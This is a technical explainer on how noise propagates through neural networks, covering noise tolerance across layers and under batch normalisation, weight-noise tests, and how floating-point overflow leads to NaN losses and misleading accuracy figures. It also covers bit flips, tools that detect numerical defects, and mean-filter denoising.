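Noise can also enter the activations directly, as additive noise, x + σZ, or multiplicative noise, x(1 + σZ), where Z is again drawn from a standard Gaussian. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues, 2018) works out how each kind accumulates. The analysis assumes very wide, fully connected layers with independent Gaussian weights, as at the start of training, so it does not cover convolutions or trained weights. The paper checks the analysis in simulations with 1,000 units per layer.

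For ReLU and a weight variance of 2/n, the two recursions are

additive: q_next = q + 2σ²
multiplicative: q_next = q(1 + σ²)

Additive noise contributes a fixed amount per layer, so q grows linearly with depth. Multiplicative noise grows with the signal, so q grows exponentially. If q starts at 1 and σ is 0.1, additive noise raises it to 1.10 after five layers and multiplicative noise raises it to 1.05. After 200 layers, q reaches 5.0 with additive noise and 7.3 with multiplicative noise. Although weight noise is added to the weights, it follows the multiplicative pattern, with σ/σ_w in place of σ.

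Pretorius and colleagues show that smaller starting weights can cancel the growth from multiplicative noise. For this, their variance has to be 2/n divided by 1 + σ². For dropout, which sets activations to zero at random and scales up the rest, it is 2p/n, where p is the share of units kept. At p = 0.5 this gives 1/n, which is the older "Xavier" initialisation. They suggest this coincidence may help explain why dropping half the units worked so well in early ReLU networks.

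They find no such remedy for additive noise. The recursion does settle if the weight variance is below 2/n. With a variance of 1/n and σ = 0.1, for example, q levels off at 0.02. But the image's contribution then halves at every layer. After ten layers it is 0.001, against 0.02 from the noise, so the activations contain almost nothing of the image. With a bounded activation function such as tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1, the activations always have a stable size, and noise only shifts that size.

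Even a well-chosen initialisation preserves only the size of the signal. The correlation c between two signals changes at each ReLU layer to

f(c) = (c·arcsin c + √(1 − c²))/π + c/2

divided by a factor for the noise. Applying this to the example of weight noise at σ = 0.1 and n = 512 corrects the linear approximation. The correlation between the noisy and clean signals falls from 1 to 0.53, 0.33, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.24 over five layers, so it ends well above 0.04. However, the clean signal of a different picture, one that starts with a correlation of 0.4, also ends at 0.24. ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two sets of them resemble each other to some extent, and after five layers that resemblance is nearly all that remains.

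To test how this affects training, Pretorius and colleagues trained 100 ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with varying depths, dropout from none to severe, and the corrected initialisation. Validation loss became poor at about six times the depth over which the difference between c and its final value shrinks to 37% of its initial size. By that rule, the limit is about 5 layers for a network that drops half its units and about 14 for one that drops a tenth. These limits apply to plain stacks of fully connected layers.

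### Noise before and after the activation function

Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, measured the effect of depth in trained networks. They trained small MLPs with sigmoid activations (between 0 and 1) on clean MNIST digits, then added Gaussian noise to one hidden layer at a time during testing. Their noise intensity D corresponds to σ = √(2D).

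A network with one hidden layer of 20 units reached 94.2% accuracy without noise. Additive noise after the activation function had almost no effect up to σ of about 0.14, but reduced accuracy to 31.6% at σ = 1.41. Under multiplicative noise, accuracy began to fall near σ = 0.45 and was 47.8% at σ = 1.41.

This is consistent with the recursion at small depth. A sigmoid output x is below 1, so the multiplicative error xσZ is always smaller than the additive error σZ. Comparing the two types of noise at equal σ therefore compares unequal disturbances.

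Moving the noise to the input of the activation function made it much less harmful, especially when the noise was additive. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a small error shrinks to a quarter of its size or less, and even a huge error cannot push the output outside the range 0 to 1. Multiplicative noise was more harmful here because its error grows with the weighted sums that enter the sigmoid, and those sums have no upper limit.

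In networks with two or three hidden layers, noise added after the activation function did more damage the earlier it entered. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the weight matrices that the noise then passes through. Each matrix multiplies the variance of independent noise, on average, by the number of incoming units times the mean squared weight. In the network with three hidden layers of 20 units, this factor was 13.3 after the first hidden layer, 17.0 after the second and 23.8 after the third. Noise that enters earlier is multiplied by more of these factors.

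This explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so it divides the variance of small errors by at least 16, which cancels most of the growth between hidden layers. In the widest network, with layers of 350, 250 and 200 units, the growth factors were 8.9, 5.1 and 6.8. With the sigmoids included, noise from the first hidden layer should reach the logits with at most 1.2 times its original variance, and noise from the last with 6.8 times. Early noise still did more damage than late noise, the opposite of what this calculation predicts. Training may have made the later layers especially sensitive to the combinations of units that distinguish the digits, so that noise in those combinations grows along with the signal.

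Wider networks withstood noise better because each unit averages over more noisy inputs. Clean accuracy also rose with width, from 87.6% with 10 units per layer to 97.5% in the widest network, so width was not the only difference between the networks.

### Walking Noise: one layer at a time

Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They ran over 490,000 experiments with MLPs and small CNNs on four image datasets and one set of spoken commands. They placed a noise module after each layer. In some runs they switched on one module at a time, so that the noise "walked" through the network, and in others they switched on all of them together.

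They summarise each series of runs with the midpoint noise level μ, the σ at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its maximum to chance. A CIFAR-10 network that scores 70% without noise reaches its midpoint at 40%. To find μ, they fit an S-shaped curve to the measured accuracies:

accuracy(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + exp((σ − μ)/s))

Here a_max and a_min are the highest and lowest accuracies, and s sets how gradual the fall is. Fitting the whole curve makes μ less sensitive to one lucky or unlucky run and gives an error estimate.

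Some layers, often the first and last, tolerate less noise than others, so Borras and colleagues tested whether μ could guide noise reduction. They repeated the calculations in each layer and averaged the results, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of repetitions. With every layer run twice, an MNIST MLP scored 68.2% under heavy noise. It scored 87.1% when they kept the total number of runs the same but used μ to give more of them to the sensitive layers. The other networks gained less, between 2 and 9 percentage points, but the guided version scored higher in all six comparisons.

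Depth alone does not determine how much noise a whole network tolerates. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* gives midpoints for three CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise. The midpoint was 0.286 for LeNet-5, which has 12 noisy layers, and 0.154 for VGG-11, which has 27. ResNet-18 has 33 noisy layers, but its midpoint was 0.494. The thesis attributes this to ResNet-18's skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, giving the signal a path around the block. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in other ways, including the size of their activations, which affects the midpoint too.

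### Larger weights, and zeros that noise cannot change

If the noise has a fixed size, a network can reduce its effect by making the signal larger. Borras and colleagues found that training with noise produces this adaptation. They compared ordinary noisy training runs with runs that held all weights between −1 and 1. In a LeNet-5 with batch normalisation, the unrestricted weights grew to an average of 13 to 51 times the size of the restricted ones, depending on the layer. Without batch normalisation, the ratio was only 0.6 to 1.7.

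*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) describes a network that is penalized for using large weights in costly units. Without noise, the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking those weights and enlarging later ones to compensate. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 in the hidden layers discourages this, because a signal that shrinks towards 0.1 gets lost. The network could still get around the noise if it could amplify the signal beforehand without penalty, so a general penalty on large weights also applies to the layers outside the cost terms.

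Larger weights do not help against multiplicative noise, because the error grows with the signal. But Borras and colleagues found single layers where multiplicative noise with σ as high as 10¹⁰ lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, when the network had been trained with that noise and with batch normalisation. The activations in these layers had split into two groups, one near zero and one far from it. Zero times any random factor is still zero, so the next layers could use the difference between the groups even though the exact values were meaningless. Accuracy barely changed when the experimenters replaced every value with the average of its group.

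The trick fails in the last layers, where no normalisation follows to shrink the enormous values again. When both kinds of noise are strong, it also depends on which comes first. In one convolutional layer, when the multiplicative noise came first, the additive noise could be almost ten times as large before accuracy suffered. In the opposite order, the additive noise destroyed the distinction between zero and non-zero values, and accuracy fell to chance.

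### Why batch normalisation can lower the tolerance

In networks trained without noise, batch normalisation lowered the midpoint for additive noise in all ten combinations of network and dataset that Borras and colleagues tested. The midpoint fell from 1.63 to 0.33 for the CIFAR-10 MLP and from 0.25 to 0.20 for LeNet-5 on the same images.

Scale explains much of the difference. Batch normalisation brings each channel to a standard deviation of about 1, before its learned scale and shift. Noise of σ = 1 added after that step is as large as the signal. In a network without normalisation, the activations may have a standard deviation of 5, and the same noise is a fifth as large as the signal. The unnormalised network therefore has a higher midpoint even if both networks fail at the same ratio of noise to signal.

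*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* says that batch normalisation counteracts the growth of weights and so blocks a network's main defence against noise. This seems to contradict the finding that weights grew up to 51-fold with batch normalisation, but the two can both be true, depending on where the noise enters. If it enters between a layer's weights and the normalisation, larger weights help because they strengthen the signal relative to the noise before the normalisation divides both by the same number. The later layers still receive values of the usual size, so the growth does no harm there. If the noise enters after the normalisation, larger weights don't help, because the normalisation has already removed the increase in the signal. With noise at many points in the network, both cases occur.

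Scale cannot be the whole explanation, because batch normalisation also lowered the midpoint for multiplicative noise, whose ratio to the signal is the same at any scale. This drop occurred in all ten combinations but was smaller, from 0.37 to 0.30 for the CIFAR-10 MLP. A mismatch with the stored averages, like the one that noisy images cause, could explain it.

Batch normalisation is not always a disadvantage. With noise in both training and testing, it raised the additive midpoint of LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 from 1.62 to 1.95, but lowered that of the MLP from 2.89 to 2.11.

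### Three tests of weight noise

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights of a trained VGG-16 barely affected its performance on CIFAR-10, but σ = 0.02 at test time reduced it to random guessing. The paper attributes this to the noise dominating the parameter values. It also notes that activations vary about ten times as much as weights, so the same type of network can tolerate σ = 0.1 between its layers if it was trained with that noise.

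The recursion helps explain why doubling σ made such a difference. In a convolutional layer, n is the number of values each output sums over. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, and the last five have 512 input channels, so n = 9 × 512 = 4,608. If the weights still had their starting size, these five layers would have a σ_w of only 0.021, and multiplying the growth factors of all 13 layers would give a correlation with the clean signal of about 0.46 at σ = 0.01 and 0.08 at σ = 0.02. These figures are rough because training changes the weights, but they show how a small increase in σ can have a large effect after many layers.

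In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared random parameter changes with changes computed from the gradient. Their ResNet-34 scored 72.5% on ImageNet. When they picked 100 of its roughly 22 million parameters at random and moved each one up or down by 1, accuracy stayed at 72.5%. When they used the gradient to choose the 100 parameters and the directions, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance.

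This contrast says little about random noise throughout a network, because the random test left nearly every parameter alone. Sun and colleagues also changed all the parameters at once:

| Change to every parameter | ImageNet, random signs | ImageNet, signs from the gradient | CIFAR-10, random signs | CIFAR-10, signs from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
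| ±0.001 | about 72.5% | 22.2% | about 94.3% | 36.1% |
| ±0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |
| ±0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Random changes had to be at least ten times as large to do similar damage because, as with pixels, a random change has hardly any component along the gradient. At ±0.1, however, random changes destroyed the network just as completely.

Depth also mattered when Sun and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 network into four groups of layers and used gradients to choose changes to 100 parameters in one group at a time. At one size of change, accuracy fell to between 12% and 14% when they altered any of the first three groups, but only to 92.5% when they altered the last. Errors in the last group pass through fewer layers, but each of its outputs also sums over more weights, which dilutes a change to any one of them.

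The third test is the uniform-noise test in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, where accuracy fell to near chance once the noise was well above the weights' standard deviation. The networks were MLPs with one hidden layer of 64 units, and each separated only two classes of MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothes, so chance accuracy was 50%. Networks withstood more noise when the task was easier, such as separating 0 from 7 rather than 7 from 9, which look more alike.

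### Why the σ values are not comparable

σ is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights, which is easy to prove for a ReLU network. Multiplying one layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every image, because scaling ReLU's input by 10 also scales its output by 10. But relative to the weights, noise of σ = 0.02 is now ten times weaker in the first of these layers and ten times stronger in the second. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore respond differently to the same σ. Batch normalisation allows even more freedom, because the weights in front of it can take almost any scale without affecting the output.

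Dividing σ by the standard deviation of each layer's weights removes this ambiguity. The papers on VGG-16 and ResNet-34 give σ or the size of the change in absolute terms, but the standard deviation of the weights at initialization provides a rough scale for comparison. For 3 × 3 filters, it falls from 0.059 with 64 input channels to 0.021 with 512.

| Test | Noise | Noise ÷ starting size of weights | Accuracy |
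|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian, σ = 0.01 | 0.17 to 0.48 | almost unchanged |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian, σ = 0.02 | 0.34 to 0.96 | chance |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | ±0.01 | 0.17 to 0.48 | 94.3% → 75.1% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | ±0.01 | 0.17 to 0.48 | 72.5% → 30.3% |
| ResNet-34, both datasets | ±0.1 | 1.7 to 4.8 | chance |
| Small MLPs, two classes | uniform | well above 1 (measured) | near chance |

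On this scale the results are much closer together. All the networks failed when the noise was larger than the weights, and VGG-16 failed when the noise was about as large as the weights in its widest layers. The small MLPs have only two layers of weights, so errors have few layers to build up through.

The ratio alone does not determine how much accuracy a network loses. At ±0.01, the same type of network lost about a fifth of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than half on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and probably smaller margins between them. The ratios are also estimated from starting weights. Sun and colleagues trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, so the true ratios for their networks may be higher. Results from weight-noise tests are easiest to interpret when they include σ together with the standard deviation of the trained weights in each layer, the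 depth of the network and the number of classes.

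## How losses and gradients become NaN

Noise can produce NaN by making a number too large for the format in which the computer stores it.

### The range of a floating-point number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a mantissa and an exponent. The number 0.15625, for example, is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its mantissa is 1.25 and its exponent is −3. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the mantissa bits determine its precision. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, compare the limits of four common formats:

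| Format | Exponent bits | Largest finite value | Smallest positive value | exp(x) overflows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | x = 11.09 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | x = 88.7 |
| 32-bit | 8 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | x = 88.7 |
| 64-bit | 11 | 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | x = 710 |

The bfloat16 format also has 16 bits, but its larger exponent gives it nearly the range of a 32-bit number. That leaves fewer bits for precision, so neighbouring bfloat16 values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, compared with 0.00098 in the ordinary 16-bit format.

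### Operations with no defined result

Suppose a program calculates 300 × 300 − 299 × 300 in 16-bit floating-point numbers. The answer is 300, which fits, but both products exceed the format's maximum of 65,504, so the computer stores each as infinity. It then subtracts infinity from infinity and gets NaN, because infinity here stands for any number that was too large, and the difference could be anything.

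The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Special Floating-Point Values and Performance* lists zero times infinity and zero divided by zero as two other operations that give NaN. The first can happen when a ReLU unit outputs zero and the weight it is multiplied by has overflowed to infinity, which makes the product NaN instead of zero. Zero divided by zero has no sensible value because, as x approaches zero, x/x approaches 1 but 2x/x approaches 2. It can occur in a normalisation layer when all the values in a channel are equal, because their differences from the mean and their standard deviation are then both zero. Programs usually add a small constant to the variance to prevent this.

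Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. Each output of a fully connected layer sums over all the inputs, so a single NaN activation turns the whole next layer into NaN, even where the weights are zero. Some operations hide the NaN instead. A ReLU written as "keep x if x > 0, otherwise return 0" turns NaN into 0, because NaN > 0 is false.

### Softmax with a large logit

Softmax can produce NaN when a program evaluates the formula as written. For three classes with logits 12, 10 and 0, the exponentials should be 162,755, 22,026 and 1. The first is too large for a 16-bit number, so the computer stores infinity, and the sum is infinity too. The second and third classes get probabilities of zero, while the first gets infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. In 32-bit numbers, a logit of 90 has the same effect.

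The sum of exponentials in the softmax can also overflow when no single exponential does. With a thousand classes and every logit at 4.5, each exponential is about 90, but their sum is about 90,000, which exceeds the float16 maximum of 65,504.

The usual fix is to subtract the largest logit from all of them first. The logits become 0, −2 and −12, their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.000006, and the probabilities are 0.881, 0.119 and 0.000005. The original formula should have given the same probabilities, because subtracting a constant m from every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(−m), which cancels in the division. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains that no exponential can exceed one after the largest logit is subtracted.

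Blanchard and colleagues show that the shifted formula is about as accurate as the original. They advise against a popular variant that avoids the division by computing exp(xⱼ − log Σₖ exp(xₖ)), because a small error in the logarithm can become a large relative error in the probability.

The shift works only if the logits are finite. If the largest logit has overflowed, the program subtracts infinity from infinity and produces the NaN that the shift was meant to prevent.

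### The logarithm of zero

Computing the loss requires taking the logarithm of a probability, and very small probabilities can round to zero. Suppose two classes have logits 20 and 0, and the second class is correct. After the shift, the exponentials are 1 and 0.000000002. The second is below the smallest positive 16-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The floating-point standard defines the logarithm of zero as minus infinity, so the computed loss is infinite when it should be 20.

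Backpropagation then turns the infinite loss into a NaN gradient. The derivative of −log p is −1/p, which is minus infinity at p = 0, and the derivative of softmax is p(1 − p), which is zero there. The chain rule multiplies the two, and minus infinity times zero is NaN.

*TwinTURBO* (2025) gives the standard remedy, which is to compute the logarithm directly from the logits, with m as the largest of them:

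log pᵢ = xᵢ − m − log Σₖ exp(xₖ − m)

In the example this is 0 − 20 − log(1 + 0) = −20, so the loss is 20. At least one term in the sum is exp(0) = 1, so the program never takes the logarithm of zero. The same failure occurs with 32-bit numbers when the logits are about 104 apart, and the same formula prevents it.

The loss can also become NaN when the prediction is correct and the data contain no noise. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a real program with two classes, which computes softmax and then takes the logarithms of both p and 1 − p. For the input (10, −10) and weights of ±5, the logits are about 101 and −101, and the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0. The first class is correct, so the second class's label is 0. The loss formula multiplies that label by the logarithm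 of the second class's probability, and zero times minus infinity is NaN. Li and colleagues found a single training example that produces these weights in one step at a learning rate of 1.

Some programmers avoid the problem by clipping, for example by replacing any probability below 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻⁷. Of 13 repairs by developers that Li and colleagues examined, 12 restricted values to a range. Clipping removes the infinity, but it makes the loss constant below the limit, so the gradient there is zero and the network learns nothing from the images it gets most badly wrong. Computing the loss from the logits removes the infinity without zeroing the gradient.

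### How deep must a noisy network be to overflow?

Weight noise with σ = 0.1 and 512 inputs per unit multiplies the mean square of the signal by 3.56 at each layer, so the typical size of an activation grows by a factor of √3.56, or 1.89. If no layer normalises the values, a typical activation that starts at 1 passes the 16-bit limit of 65,504 at about layer 18 and the 32-bit limit at about layer 140. The largest of 512 activations is around three times the typical one, so it passes the 16-bit limit about two layers earlier. Computing a variance in 16-bit numbers overflows even sooner, by layer 9, because it squares the activations, and the square of any value above 256 exceeds the limit.

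The network loses its accuracy long before that, within about five layers. With milder noise, most networks have too few layers to overflow. At σ = 0.02, the growth would take about 228 layers to pass even the 16-bit limit.

### From one noisy step to NaN weights

Training is more fragile because a large activation also produces a large gradient, which changes the weights. The gradient at the logits never exceeds 1 in size, but the gradient for a weight is this gradient multiplied by the activation entering the weight and by any later weights on the path to the output.

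Suppose two weights in a row, both equal to 1, turn an activation x into the score w₂w₁x for a wrong class. The correct class has a fixed score of 0, so training should lower the wrong class's score. With a learning rate of 0.1 and x = 1, the wrong class has a predicted probability of 0.73, and one training step lowers each weight from 1 to 0.93 and the score from 1 to 0.86.

Now suppose noise has raised x to 1,000, which takes about 11 layers if values grow by a factor of 1.89 per layer. The gradient for each weight is 1,000, and the update subtracts 100, so both weights become −99. Their product is 9,801, and the score rises from 1,000 to 9.8 million. The step was in the right direction but so large that it made the error almost ten thousand times worse.

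In 16-bit numbers the score is already infinite. In 32-bit numbers, if training keeps repeating the same input, each step multiplies the score by 9,801, and the ninth step takes it past the 32-bit limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸, so it becomes infinite too. Even a numerically stable loss then subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives NaN. The gradients are therefore also NaN, and updating the weights with them makes every weight NaN.

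A run can recover if the noise stops before the weights become NaN, but clean steps can't repair them after that. With both weights at −99 and a clean input of x = 1, each step shrinks the weights by about a tenth, so they return to roughly their original size after about 45 steps.

The threshold in this example is x = 20. Above it, each repeated step makes the weights larger, although activations of that size are far too small to overflow. The example also leaves out ReLU. If a ReLU followed the first weight, a weight of −99 would make the ReLU's output zero for every positive x. The gradients for both weights would then be zero too, so this part of the network would stop learning even though nothing overflowed.

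### What clipping, scaling and normalisation leave unrepaired

Gradient clipping limits the size of an update. If the gradient over all the weights is longer than a chosen limit c, the program scales it down to length c. In the example, the gradient (1,000, 1,000) has length 1,414. With c = 1, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), the weights move from 1 to 0.93, and the score falls from 1,000 to 864.

Gradient clipping only helps if it happens before the gradient overflows. If one entry is infinite, the gradient's length is infinite and the clipping multiplier is zero. The finite entries then become zero, and the infinite entry becomes zero times infinity, which is NaN. If one entry is already NaN, the length is NaN too, and clipping spreads the NaN to every weight in the network. Clipping also preserves the gradient's direction, so it shortens a step that is mostly noise but doesn't reduce the proportion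 of noise.

Loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit numbers. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ would round to zero, but if the program multiplies the loss by 1,024 before backpropagation, the gradient becomes about 10⁻⁵, which the format can store. The program then divides the gradients by 1,024 before it updates the weights. Scaling also makes overflow more likely, since a gradient of 100 becomes 102,400, which is too large for the format. Many programs therefore check the scaled gradients, skip the update if any is infinite or NaN, and try a smaller factor next time. Skipping protects the weights from an occasional bad batch, but if the activations overflow before the program computes the loss, changing the factor doesn't affect them, and the program skips every step.

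Using bfloat16 mostly removes the need for loss scaling, but its coarse precision can erase small weight updates. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, because the next larger bfloat16 value is 1.0078. Training programs therefore commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights.

Bounded activation functions stop values from growing from layer to layer, though the last layer usually doesn't have one. ReLU6, for example, returns 6 for any input above 6. With 512 inputs and weights between −1 and 1, a weighted sum in the next layer can't exceed 3,072 before the bias is added. But a unit that noise has pushed to 6 no longer reflects the image, and its gradient is zero.

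Normalisation by the current batch also cancels the growth, as long as every value is finite. One infinite activation makes the channel's mean infinite and its variance NaN, and the layer then returns NaN for that channel in every image of the batch. Batch normalisation also updates its stored averages during the forward pass, so skipping the weight update doesn't remove a NaN from them. The NaN stays there because any average that includes NaN is NaN. Training can then continue normally because it uses batch statistics, but every test returns NaN because it uses the stored averages.

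### Why noisy tests usually stay finite

Adding noise to a trained network's images creates none of this feedback, because the weights are fixed. The pixels are also bounded. Li and colleagues use pixels between 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1 as realistic ranges for a ResNet-50. In a fully connected network with those ranges and no bias terms, a sum over 784 pixels can't exceed 784, and each later layer with 512 inputs multiplies that limit by at most 512. Even at these limits, the sums would still fit in 32-bit floating-point numbers through 13 such layers after the first. Real sums are far smaller because positive and negative terms cancel. A numerically stable loss is finite when the logits are finite.

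Gaussian noise without clipping has no strict bound, but fewer than one draw in 10²² is more than ten standard deviations from zero.

Weight noise can produce NaN if a test program adds it to every stored number. Batch normalisation takes the square root of a stored variance. If that variance is 0.005, noise with σ = 0.02 makes it negative 40% of the time, and the square root of a negative number is NaN. Because this failure comes from perturbing the variance, it doesn't show how well the weights tolerate noise.

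*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image stayed finite under strong input noise. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly, the gradient's length rose smoothly as Gaussian noise increased. A second test started from 1,000 adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images. At first the noise restored the correct labels, while the gradient for the correct class shrank and the gradient for the adversarial class grew. With much more noise, the predictions became random and the lengths of the two gradients converged to a single value. One plausible reason is that the noise had drowned out the image, so neither class had a special relation to the input. These experiments didn't update any weights, so they cannot rule out the training failure described above.

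Strong noise during training does not always produce NaN either. In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, a small CIFAR-10 network trained with multiplicative noise of κ = 1.8 still reached 49.88% accuracy on clean images. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) describes MLPs trained on MNIST images with very strong additive Gaussian noise. Their clean accuracy fell as the noise increased, but their logits, averaged over many networks, closely matched those of a simple predictor based on the average image of each class. Both papers used small networks and applied noise only to the input, so the noise had few layers in which to grow.

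### Flipped exponent bits

A single flipped bit in faulty memory can change a weight far more than Gaussian noise does. Noise with σ = 0.02 would practically never move a weight by more than 0.2. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a weight of 0.15625, or 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping one of the lower mantissa bits changes it to 0.15625828, but flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, about 5 × 10³⁷. Multiplying that by an activation above 6.4 gives infinity. The same exponent flip turns a weight of exactly 1 directly into infinity and a weight of 1.5 into NaN, because the 32-bit format reserves an exponent of all ones for infinity and NaN.

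Hong and colleagues studied 19 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most of them, 40% to 50% of the parameters had at least one bit that, when flipped, reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In the five networks where they compared flip directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did this much damage, because these enlarge the exponent. Positive weights were more vulnerable than negative ones, because ReLU removes the huge negative values that a flip in a negative weight usually produces. When they replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable parameters in an MNIST network rose from 50% to 99%.

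Batch normalisation hardly helped. It keeps typical weights small, but a flipped exponent bit still makes a small weight enormous. ReLU6 cut the vulnerable share in an AlexNet from 47% to 3%, because it caps huge activations before they reach the next layer.

In *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks*, Emonds, Xi and Fröning (2024) instead flipped random bits in stored activations. An 11-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 lost half of its advantage over guessing at about 2 flips per million bits, and all of it at about 10 per million. When only mantissa bits could flip, accuracy held until about one bit in ten was wrong. Storing the activations as 8-bit integers raised the tolerable flip rate more than 500-fold, because flipping a bit in an integer can only change it by a power of two within a narrow range.

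They also tried to retrain the network with flipped bits. They report that this "fails" when every bit can flip, but they do not establish the cause or say whether the loss became NaN. Overflow is a likely explanation, since flipping one exponent bit can easily cause it. Even if overflow was the cause, the result would not apply to Gaussian noise.

### NaN counted as a class

Programs often keep running after a NaN without any warning. Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* that graphics processors, which run most neural networks, lack the exception flags that ordinary processors use to record invalid operations. Programmers have to insert their own checks. Of the 397 numerical bugs they studied, 45% produced wrong results rather than error messages or slow programs.

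A classifier whose logits are all NaN can still have a plausible accuracy. If the program picks class 0 for every image, it gets 980 of the 10,000 MNIST test images right, or 9.8%. The program picks the class with argmax, the function that finds the position of the largest value. In an example from NumPy's documentation, argmax receives NaN and 4 and returns position 0, the position of the NaN. When several values tie, NumPy returns the first, so logits that are all NaN give class 0. On ImageNet, which has 50 validation images per class, the same fault gives exactly 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

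According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.argmax* also returns the first position for ties, but the documentation does not mention NaN. In a forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, however, a user of version 1.6 reports that four equal values gave the last position, and a reply recalls that version 1.7 fixed this. If version 1.6 treated NaNs the same way, an MNIST network that output only NaNs would have predicted 9 every time and scored 10.09%.

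NaN doesn't always lower accuracy. In the softmax example with logits 12, 10 and 0, only the largest logit overflowed, so the probabilities were NaN, 0 and 0. NumPy's argmax treats NaN as larger than any number, so it returns the first class, which is also the one with the largest logit. A program that computes accuracy from these probabilities can report a normal score while its loss is NaN. If two logits overflow, argmax returns whichever comes first, even if the other is larger, and accuracy starts to drop.

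NumPy also has a function called nanargmax, which ignores NaNs and raises an error if a row contains nothing else.

### Finding numerical defects before they cause a failure

Several tools search a program for operations that could produce NaN. DEBAR, described by Li and colleagues, calculates the range of values that can reach each operation. In their two-class example, inputs, weights and added constants between −10 and 10 give logits between −210 and 210. The softmax output then ranges from 0 to 1, and rounding can make it exactly 0, so DEBAR flags the logarithm that follows. This method can raise false alarms because a range may include values that never occur in practice.

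To check whether a failure is possible, GRIST follows gradients towards an input and weights that trigger it. This is the same idea as an adversarial attack, but the goal is NaN instead of a wrong label. Li and colleagues' tool, RANUM, adds random starting points, a search for training data that would produce such weights, and suggested repairs. On 63 network programs with 79 known defects, RANUM triggered every defect, about 17 times faster than GRIST. Its repairs were at least as good as the developers' in 37 of 40 cases.

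Random noise may miss the defects that these guided searches find. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, note that many numerical bugs appear only with specially constructed inputs. They trained a small model for each of 61 risky functions to predict whether larger or smaller inputs would bring the function closer to failure. Using these predictions, their tool found all 79 known defects and 13 new ones in 15 programs from GitHub.

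Some numerical bugs give finite but wrong answers, which a check for NaN would not catch. PyTorch's cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, replaces any vector length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero. For one pair of vectors, it returned 0.84 when the correct value was 0.91. Another bug made a program for brain scans report "no tumor" when it should have reported a tumor.

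## Filters, pooling and local inhibition that reduce noise

Averaging neighbouring pixels recovers part of an image hidden by noise, because neighbours usually show the same thing while their noise is independent. Most architectures that resist noise do some version of this, and they lose fine detail as a result.

### What a mean filter keeps and loses

A k × k mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of the k² pixels around it. If the noise on each pixel is independent and has variance σ², the sum of k² of them has noise variance k²σ². Dividing the sum by k² divides its variance by k⁴, which leaves

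σ²/k²

The standard deviation therefore falls from σ to σ/k, so a 3 × 3 mean filter reduces noise from σ = 0.3 to σ = 0.1. For other filters, the output variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1/9 for the 3 × 3 mean, but 12 for the edge filter in the batch normalisation example, so the edge filter amplifies noise.

A second mean filter helps much less than the first, because neighbouring outputs of the first filter share most of their pixels, so their noise is no longer independent. The first 3 × 3 filter cuts the variance to 0.111σ², and the second only halves it, to 0.055σ². The remaining noise forms soft blotches several pixels wide, which are harder to tell from real shapes than single specks are.

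The filter also blurs the picture. Its benefit depends on how the size of a feature compares with the size of the window:

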